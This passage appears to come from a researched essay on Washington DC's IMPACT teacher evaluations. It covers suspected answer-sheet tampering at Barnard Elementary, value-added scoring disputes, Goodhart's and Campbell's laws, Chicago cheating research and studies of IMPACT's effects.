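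Fourteen of Wysocki's 25 students came from Barnard Elementary, one of the 41 schools that the testing company flagged for erasures in 2010. Turque reported that 29% of Barnard's fourth-graders scored as advanced readers that year, roughly five times the citywide share. Wysocki said that some students with advanced scores could barely read when they entered her class. MacFarland's other fifth-grade teacher, whom administrators also rated highly, lost their job too, as one would expect if both classes had taken in students with inflated scores.

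This evidence has gaps. Turque does not say whether the flagged classrooms at Barnard were fourth-grade, or how many of the 14 students had advanced scores. Wysocki wrote to her superiors in February 2011, before USA Today's story, that she was "getting a little nervous about testing", but the quoted words don't mention inflated scores. Inflation at Barnard in 2010 also cannot explain her low value-added score the year before, when observers saw weaknesses in her teaching.

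The inflation would also have to be large to explain the whole shortfall. With the reported coefficients, and assuming that both subjects were inflated, the 14 students' earlier scores would need to have been about 11 points too high on average to explain the reading shortfall and at least 13 points too high to explain the math shortfall. But Wysocki needed to close only enough of the gap to reach 250 points. That amount depends on DCPS's conversion to the four-point scale, which Isenberg and Hock do not give.

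Jason Kamras, the DCPS personnel chief, told Turque that the Barnard data were "suggestive" of a problem, but that DCPS could do nothing without clear evidence. He defended Wysocki's rating and called such a large gap between observation and value-added scores "quite rare". He was right that the erasures did not prove cheating, but DCPS could have investigated further, which Wysocki could not. Her students' inflated earlier scores could plausibly explain at least part of her low score, but this remains unproven, mainly because nobody seems to have made the comparisons that would test it.

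Records that existed at the time could have gone a long way toward deciding the matter:

- The number of wrong-to-right erasures on each of the 14 students' 2010 answer sheets.
- The same students' scores in 2009, which would reveal a sudden jump in 2010.
- Their first DC BAS practice test in the fall of 2010, taken soon after they reached MacFarland.
- The 2011 results of other Barnard fourth-graders who went on to different teachers. If they also fell far short of their predictions, the fault probably lay in the earlier scores.

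Mathematica could also have recalculated Wysocki's score with the 2009 results as the starting point. Looking only at the 11 students who had not come from Barnard would have been less useful, because the firm's minimum was 15.

### O'Neil's criticisms and the replies

O'Neil used the case to argue that value-added models are opaque, that nobody checks whether their results are right, and that the people they harm cannot appeal. In a published reply, Mathematica called many of the book's claims about these models "hyped". It objected first that value-added was never the sole measure, and that O'Neil mentions its 50% weight but then argues as if nothing else counted. This is a fair criticism of the book's general picture but a weaker defense in Wysocki's case, where the value-added score outweighed good results on the other half of her rating.

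O'Neil called the model a black box and a closely guarded corporate secret. She described a math teacher, Sarah Bax, who pressed Kamras for an explanation for months until he told her to wait for a technical report. Mathematica replied that it had published five technical reports covering 2010 to 2014 and had put very similar program code online for free, so the method was not secret by 2016.

O'Neil's complaint fits the early years better. When DCPS dismissed its first teachers under IMPACT in July 2010, a critic writing in The Hechinger Report objected that no technical report was available. The first one, Isenberg and Hock's *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added for IMPACT and TEAM in DC* (2010), is dated August 20, several weeks after the dismissals. The critic relied on the DCPS guidebook and accused the district of subtracting fourth-grade scores from fifth-grade scores, although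 the two tests used different scales. The model in the later reports doesn't do this, since it first converts scores to a common scale within each grade. The only public description was misleading, so the critic had apparently attacked a method that Mathematica didn't use.

Wysocki was in a better position, at least in principle, because the report for her year, Isenberg and Hock's *Design of Value-Added Models for IMPACT and TEAM in DC Public Schools* (2011), is dated May 13, two months before her dismissal. But the DCPS guidebook told teachers only that a "sophisticated statistical model" isolated their impact, and promised training later. Even a teacher who understood the equations could not have checked her own score without other students' data and the formula for the four-point scale. Mathematica has the stronger argument about secrecy, but O'Neil is right that teachers could not verify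 the scores used to decide whether they kept their jobs.

O'Neil argued that the district fired teachers with low scores, counted their departure as a success, and never learned whether the scores were right. Mathematica replied that classroom observations served as a check, because district leaders would notice if value-added scores consistently conflicted with the observations. It also said that DCPS would lose students to charter and suburban schools if it managed its teachers badly, and cited research finding that teaching in the district had improved.

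The claim that there was no feedback is too strong. DCPS's *IMPACT Plus* announced a cut in the value-added weight from 50% to 35% in response to teachers' comments, and OSSE approved nine changes to the model for 2012-13 after a year of research. Isenberg and Hock also cite outside evidence from a Los Angeles experiment by Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger, who compared pairs of teachers and then randomly assigned classes to them. Differences in the teachers' earlier value-added scores predicted differences in how the new classes did. This is the kind of test O'Neil said was missing, though it covered only schools whose principals agreed to take part.

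However, this feedback was unlikely to catch a mistake about one teacher. Competition from charter schools would not reveal that a class had arrived with inflated scores. The observations did conflict with Wysocki's score, but DCPS called the conflict rare and kept the score. None of the nine changes dealt with suspicious earlier scores.

O'Neil also thought it laughable to judge a teacher on the scores of 25 or 30 students. Mathematica accounted for the small samples by using shrinkage in its models and reporting a margin of error for each teacher. Both precautions were sensible, but the IMPACT total used a single number for each component, so a teacher just below 250 points got no benefit from the margin of error.

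Taken literally, O'Neil's claim that nobody can appeal is wrong. In August 2011 Wysocki appealed to a panel of three central-office staff and described her suspicions about Barnard. The panel upheld her dismissal in December. It said that she should have gone to the district's accountability office sooner, but that this would have made no difference, because investigations of cheating were outside the scope of the appeals process. "As a result," it wrote, her value-added score "remains valid". But the panel's lack of authority to examine the earlier scores was no reason to think they were accurate.

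DCPS officials said they had told Wysocki in July to send the accountability office specific information, including names, and never heard back. She thought her appeal letter would be enough to start an investigation. She could have followed up, but as a fifth-grade teacher at another school, she was in a poor position to name whoever might have changed answers at Barnard. Education Week had reported in 2010 that the union contract let teachers challenge the evaluation procedure but not the scores.

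Kate Walsh, president of the National Council on Teacher Quality, a group that promotes stricter teacher evaluation, defended the district in a letter to the Post, *Accountability is more important than one teacher* (Walsh, 2012). She pointed out that a principal could ask for a waiver of a teacher's dismissal, and presumed that Wysocki's had not. That would be odd, because the principal, Andre Samuels, recommended her "without reservation" for other jobs. Samuels did not answer Turque's calls, so his reasons are unknown. The waiver is a real answer to the claim that the formula left no room for human judgment, but it depended on the principal's willingness to ask and would have left the score uncorrected. Of O'Neil's criticisms, the one about appeals holds up best, if it means that no one hearing an appeal would examine the data.

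Walsh also argued that every employer makes some wrong decisions and that one story cannot discredit a system. One case indeed cannot show how often the system erred, but inherited inflation was a systematic error that could affect any teacher who received many students from a school where adults had changed answers. The district had a list of flagged schools it could use to start looking for affected teachers.

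Wysocki was out of work for only a few days. O'Neil wrote that a poor school had lost a good teacher and a rich school had gained one, but it is doubtful that the new school was rich. Although Hybla Valley Elementary was in affluent Fairfax County, half of Wysocki's 18 students there were children of immigrants, and Turque said that it was not an easy posting.

### The scoring errors of 2012-13

DCPS did change value-added ratings when Mathematica itself reported a mistake. In December 2013 the district disclosed that 44 teachers had received wrong ratings for the previous school year, 22 too high and 22 too low. The 44, one of whom had lost their job, were about 1% of all DCPS teachers but 10% of those with value-added scores, according to *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013).

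The cause was a missing suffix in the program code, which Politico (2014) traced to an upgrade earlier in 2013. Mathematica had held 40 hours of meetings to review the updated model and had paid independent programmers to read the code line by line, but nobody noticed the error until another routine check in November. By then DCPS had paid bonuses and dismissed teachers. The corrected scores differed very little from the originals, but enough to move teachers across a cut-off. One dismissed teacher should have been rated "minimally effective" instead of "ineffective".

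According to a Washington Post report reprinted in *Impacted By IMPACT* (2013), the other corrections moved 3 teachers up to "highly effective", 12 to "effective" and 6 to "developing", a rating that DCPS had added after Wysocki was fired. The three teachers now rated "highly effective" received bonuses of $15,000 each. DCPS offered the dismissed teacher a job and back pay, and it did not lower anyone's rating.

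Kamras blamed the contractor. "We (DCPS) made no mistakes," he wrote in an e-mail quoted in Education Next's *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed Up DC IMPACT Ratings*. But in his letter to the union, which appears in HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative*, he also admitted that DCPS had failed to tell teachers clearly that it gave administrators' observations more weight than those of its visiting evaluators. DCPS recalculated the observation scores that this weighting had lowered.

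The coding error came two years after Wysocki's dismissal and had nothing to do with cheating, but it bears on the dispute over feedback and appeals. Mathematica's checks eventually caught the error, and DCPS compensated the teachers who had lost out. But a teacher with a wrong score had no practical way to discover a missing suffix in the contractor's code, and the dismissed teacher's rating was corrected only because Mathematica found the mistake.

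## What the case shows about Goodhart's law, and what later studies of IMPACT found

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities.

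The social scientist Donald Campbell (1976) reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. He argued that the more a society bases its decisions on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but not once scores became the goal. The education historian Ravitch (2012), in *What Is Campbell’s Law*, used the law to explain why high-stakes testing promotes cheating. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, replied in a commentary that Campbell considered measurement essential and wanted safeguards against manipulation. They can both be right, because Campbell's law predicts more pressure to cheat as the stakes rise, but how much cheating follows also depends on security, which was poor at Noyes.

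### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated deliberate manipulation from failures that need no dishonesty:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest or lowest scores also means choosing the luckiest or unluckiest people.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range, but not at extreme values.
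- Causal: whoever is in charge acts in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills makes scores less informative about the subject.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the measure.

If adults in Washington changed students' answers, that was an adversarial failure. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that involves rewards a "cobra effect", after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, a reward makes the measure a goal in addition to the goals a person already had. A teacher who wanted students to learn now also wants high scores, and can raise them by changing answers, without any learning. But if students made the corrections themselves and without help, their scores were accurate and the erasures are not an example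 of Goodhart's law.

Wysocki's low score could reflect either an adversarial or a regressional failure. If staff at Barnard inflated her students' earlier scores, the failure was adversarial, although she manipulated nothing herself. If they did not, she may simply have been unlucky, which would make the failure regressional. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that true teacher effects have a standard deviation of 4 and the typical error is 3. A teacher with an estimate of −6 then has about one chance in 18 of being better than average. A district that dismisses many teachers with such estimates will therefore dismiss some above-average ones, even if nobody cheats. That would be a serious problem with value-added scores, but it would not support Strathern's version of the law, because the scores would have been just as noisy before anyone used them as a target.

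### Why IMPACT cannot explain the 2008 erasures

Teachers' fear of a bad IMPACT rating cannot explain the erasures at most of the flagged schools. The testing company flagged the most schools for 2008, two years before the first test that could count toward IMPACT. In 2009, anyone who expected IMPACT had, if anything, a reason not to inflate scores, because that year's scores became the starting point for the next year's value-added scores.

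The number of flagged schools also fell slightly, from 46 to 41, when IMPACT began. This is only weak evidence that IMPACT caused no cheating, since security had changed and the counts don't show how far each classroom exceeded the limit. IMPACT could even have spread cheating, because a teacher whose students arrived with inflated scores would have needed to inflate them again to avoid a low rating.

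The incentives in place by April 2008 were the federal sanctions, the TEAM awards and the insecurity of principals' jobs. The federal sanctions had existed for years, so they could explain long-standing cheating but not a sudden increase in 2008. The TEAM awards fit such an increase better, because staff apparently learned of the new bonuses during that school year. But a teacher who altered one class's answers would have taken all the risk for a bonus that depended on the whole school's gain. Principals and test coordinators could affect many classes at once, and principals also had their jobs to protect, so the local incentives were probably strongest for the people running the schools. That would fit the high share of flagged classrooms at schools like Noyes, but it does not show that any principal tampered with tests. An innocent practice shared by all of a school's teachers would also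 fit.

Showing that any of these incentives caused cheating would require comparable erasure counts from before they took effect, and none exist for Washington. The best evidence that incentives can cause cheating comes from Chicago.

### Teacher cheating in Chicago

For *Rotten Apples* (2002), the economists Jacob and Levitt obtained every answer that Chicago students in grades three to seven gave on a yearly standardized test from 1993 to 2000. They could not count erasures because they did not have the answer sheets, so they looked for classes with two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a run of questions, or students missing easy questions while getting hard ones right.

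Some honest classes will show both signs by chance. Jacob and Levitt therefore estimated the number of cheating classes as

H − N × S × A

where H is the number of classes with both signs, N is the number of all classes, and S and A are the shares of honest classes that would show each sign. They estimated S and A from classes that looked only mildly unusual, where cheating should be rare. If the two signs were unrelated, only about 0.25% of classes would be in the top 5% for both. In Chicago, about 1.1% were.

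Jacob and Levitt concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year, or about 200 classes. They called this a minimum because their method misses subtler help, such as extra time, and much of the tampering. When they themselves altered six answers for half the students in a class, the method caught just over half of the crude cases and just over a third of the careful ones. It also produces some false alarms, which raise the estimate.

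Jacob and Levitt's method for detecting cheating did well in a direct test, which they reported in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classes where they had identified likely cheating, while classes with equally large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains. Washington could have used the same approach in 2008, since it requires only students' answers, their scores in neighboring years and a second test.

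In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back students with low scores. According to the published version of *Rotten Apples* (2003), the probation policy raised the chance of cheating by 0.43 percentage points in classes one standard deviation below average, and the promotion policy raised it by roughly 0.65 points. Together these increases would almost double the usual rate of 1.1% per subject test. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

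Other things may also have changed in Chicago at the time, and the average effect across all classes was not statistically significant. But cheating rose where the new rules put the most pressure on teachers, which is hard to explain without the incentives. Teachers also cheated most for students somewhat below the national median, who could help a school reach its target. The dismissed Noyes teacher described a similar focus on students just short of proficiency.

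Incentives were arguably weaker in Chicago than in Washington. Chicago did not close and restaff any elementary schools under the probation policy in those years, and holding students back did not affect teachers' pay. It is therefore plausible that Washington's bonuses and job threats led some staff to cheat, but the Chicago results cannot show how many did.

They also suggest that Strathern's wording is too strong. Most Chicago classes showed no sign of serious cheating, so their scores probably still reflected learning to some extent. Scores were least reliable in the classes with the largest gains, where suspicious answer patterns were far more common. A bonus for large gains, like the TEAM awards, would therefore go to cheaters disproportionately often, even if nobody cheated to get it.

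### Did the incentives also improve teaching?

The economists Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, studied IMPACT's first three years by comparing teachers just below a rating cutoff with teachers just above it. A teacher with 249 points, for example, faced dismissal without a better rating the next year, while one with 250 did not. The comparison relies on the imprecision that O'Neil criticized. Luck largely decides which side of the cutoff such teachers land on, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

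In simplified form, their equation was:

Y = αD + f(S) + θX + ε

Y is whether the teacher stayed, or the teacher's IMPACT score the next year. D is 1 for teachers below the cutoff and 0 for the rest, S is the distance from the cutoff, and X stands for teacher characteristics such as experience. The function f(S) accounts for the tendency of teachers with higher scores to do better the next year anyway. The coefficient α is the jump in Y at the cutoff, which Dee and Wyckoff attributed to the threat of dismissal.

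Dee, James and Wyckoff repeated the analysis in *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable* (2019; journal version 2021), after DCPS had added a "developing" rating between "minimally effective" and "effective".

| Teachers compared | Year of rating | Change in share leaving | Change in next IMPACT score of those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally effective with effective | 2009-10 | Up 3 to 6 points, not significant | None detected |
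| Minimally effective with effective | 2010-11 | Up 11 to 13 points | Up 12.6 points (0.27 standard deviations) |
| Highly effective with effective | 2009-10 | Down about 3 points, not significant | Up 10.9 points (0.24) |
| Minimally effective with developing | 2012-13 to 2014-15 | Up 11 points | Up 12 points (0.27), imprecise |
| Developing with effective | 2012-13 to 2014-15 | Up 5 points in one year, at least 10 in two | None detected |

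The top three rows come from Dee and Wyckoff and the others from Dee and colleagues. A gain of 12.6 points is about half of what a typical new teacher gained over three years. Dee and Wyckoff thought the threat of dismissal had no clear effect at first because teachers doubted DCPS would carry it out. It became credible in summer 2011, when the district first dismissed teachers, including Wysocki, for two "minimally effective" ratings in a row.

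The evidence is stronger for the effect on whether teachers left than for the effect on performance. The performance effect after 2012 was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship or looked only at teachers close to the cutoff. The gain among highly effective teachers in the earlier study also shrank in a narrower comparison.

The federal What Works Clearinghouse, which rates education research, was stricter. Its *WWC Review of the Report “Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance”* (2014) concluded that no analysis in the working paper met its standards, because the paper did not give enough information to judge whether missing data or prior differences between the groups had distorted the results. The objection was fair, but it did not identify an error in the paper. The follow-up study supplied much of the missing information. Among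 "minimally effective" and "developing" teachers who stayed, 5.4% of those below the cutoff and 4.2% of those above it had no score the next year, a difference that chance could easily explain.

More seriously, both studies measured improvement with the IMPACT score, which was the target. The results would look much the same if teachers had learned to raise their ratings without teaching better. To address cheating on the DC CAS, Dee and Wyckoff noted that fewer than 20% of the teachers in their sample had value-added scores and that the results held without them. Removing the teachers whose classrooms had critical test violations, at most a dozen classrooms a year, also made no practical difference.

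Removing the known violators is not very reassuring, because they were identified by inquiries that critics found inadequate. Some of the improvement among threatened teachers also came from large gains in value-added scores, which tampering could raise. The result for teachers without value-added scores is much stronger evidence, because changing DC CAS answers could have affected only the 5% of their rating based on schoolwide scores.

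These teachers could still have gamed their classroom observations, although four of the five were unannounced and outside evaluators carried out two. Threatened teachers' gains were almost the same with outside evaluators as with their own principals, but both estimates were imprecise. The threat therefore probably led some teachers to do more of what DCPS defined as good teaching, though these results don't show whether their students learned more.

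A 2017 study by Adnot and colleagues comes closer to answering it. According to Slow Boring's *D.C.'s teacher compensation reform is working*, the study found that reading achievement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when a low-rated teacher left. The study probably relied on the DC CAS too, but here the test measured the replacements' students, which makes it a better check than the departing teachers' own ratings.

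The benefit of replacing teachers seems to have faded as the weakest ones left. Dee and colleagues found that in the years just before the 2012 redesign, new teachers averaged 281 IMPACT points and departing teachers 271. Afterward, new teachers averaged 294 and departing teachers 296.

None of these studies can show IMPACT's effect on the whole district, because teachers on both sides of every cutoff worked under the system. Dee and Wyckoff's sample also bears on O'Neil's complaint about appeals. Teachers in it successfully appealed 85 of 436 initial "minimally effective" ratings in IMPACT's first year but only 3 of 303 in its second, the year for which Wysocki lost her job.

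### The national test as a check

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test of a sample of students. It gives no scores for individual schools or teachers, so school staff have little reason to cheat on it. This makes it a useful check on gains on other tests. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* warned that gains on high-stakes tests often fail to appear on tests with lower stakes.

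Washington's scores did rise on NAEP, the low-stakes test. In 2007, DCPS had lower NAEP math scores than any state or other participating city. In *A Lasting Impact*, Dee and Wyckoff (2017) described it as the fastest-improving large urban school system on NAEP and thought IMPACT had probably contributed. The improvement is good evidence that Washington's progress did not come entirely from erasures. It is weaker evidence that IMPACT helped, because mayoral control, large pay raises and changes in who attended the schools could also have raised scores.

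NAEP results also cannot show that the scores at Noyes or any other flagged school were genuine, because a district can improve while some of its schools cheat. Comparing the DC CAS and NAEP gains for the same grades between 2007 and 2009 would be more informative. A much larger rise on the DC CAS would suggest inflated scores, although teaching to the test could produce the same gap without cheating.

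### Later changes to IMPACT, and the graduation scandal

DCPS gradually made test scores less important in teachers' ratings. In 2012-13, it cut the weight of individual value-added scores to 35% and dropped the whole-school score. When a new test replaced the DC CAS in 2014-15, the district left individual value-added scores out of the ratings for two years. Dee and colleagues reported that DCPS wanted to reduce teachers' anxiety and give them time to adjust to the new test. The changes also reduced what a teacher could gain by tampering with answers.

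The ratings also came to depend more on people's judgment. The National Research Council's *An Evaluation of the Public Schools of the District of Columbia* (2015) compared IMPACT with the systems of 17 states and found that only Washington used expert teachers from outside the school as observers. It praised the use of several observers and repeated visits. These features make a rating harder to manipulate, because a friendly principal controls only part of it.

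DCPS has fired hundreds of teachers under IMPACT, according to Education Week (2019), but low ratings have become uncommon. Slow Boring reported that 1% of teachers were rated "ineffective," nearly all of whom lost their jobs, and 3% were rated "minimally effective," about a third of whom lost theirs.

In 2017-18 a scandal that began at Ballou High School cast doubt on another of the district's measures, its graduation rate. DCPS had awarded diplomas to students who had not met the requirements. Dee and colleagues recounted that school leaders had manipulated attendance and course-credit records, or pressed teachers to do so, to reach their schools' targets. Graduation and attendance did not count toward teachers' IMPACT scores, so Dee and colleagues argued that the scandal did not undermine their findings. Graduation rates could, however, play a small part in principals' evaluations. The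 scandal is in one respect better evidence for Campbell's law than the erasures, because school staff are known to have altered the records, and the targets they were trying to meet are also known.
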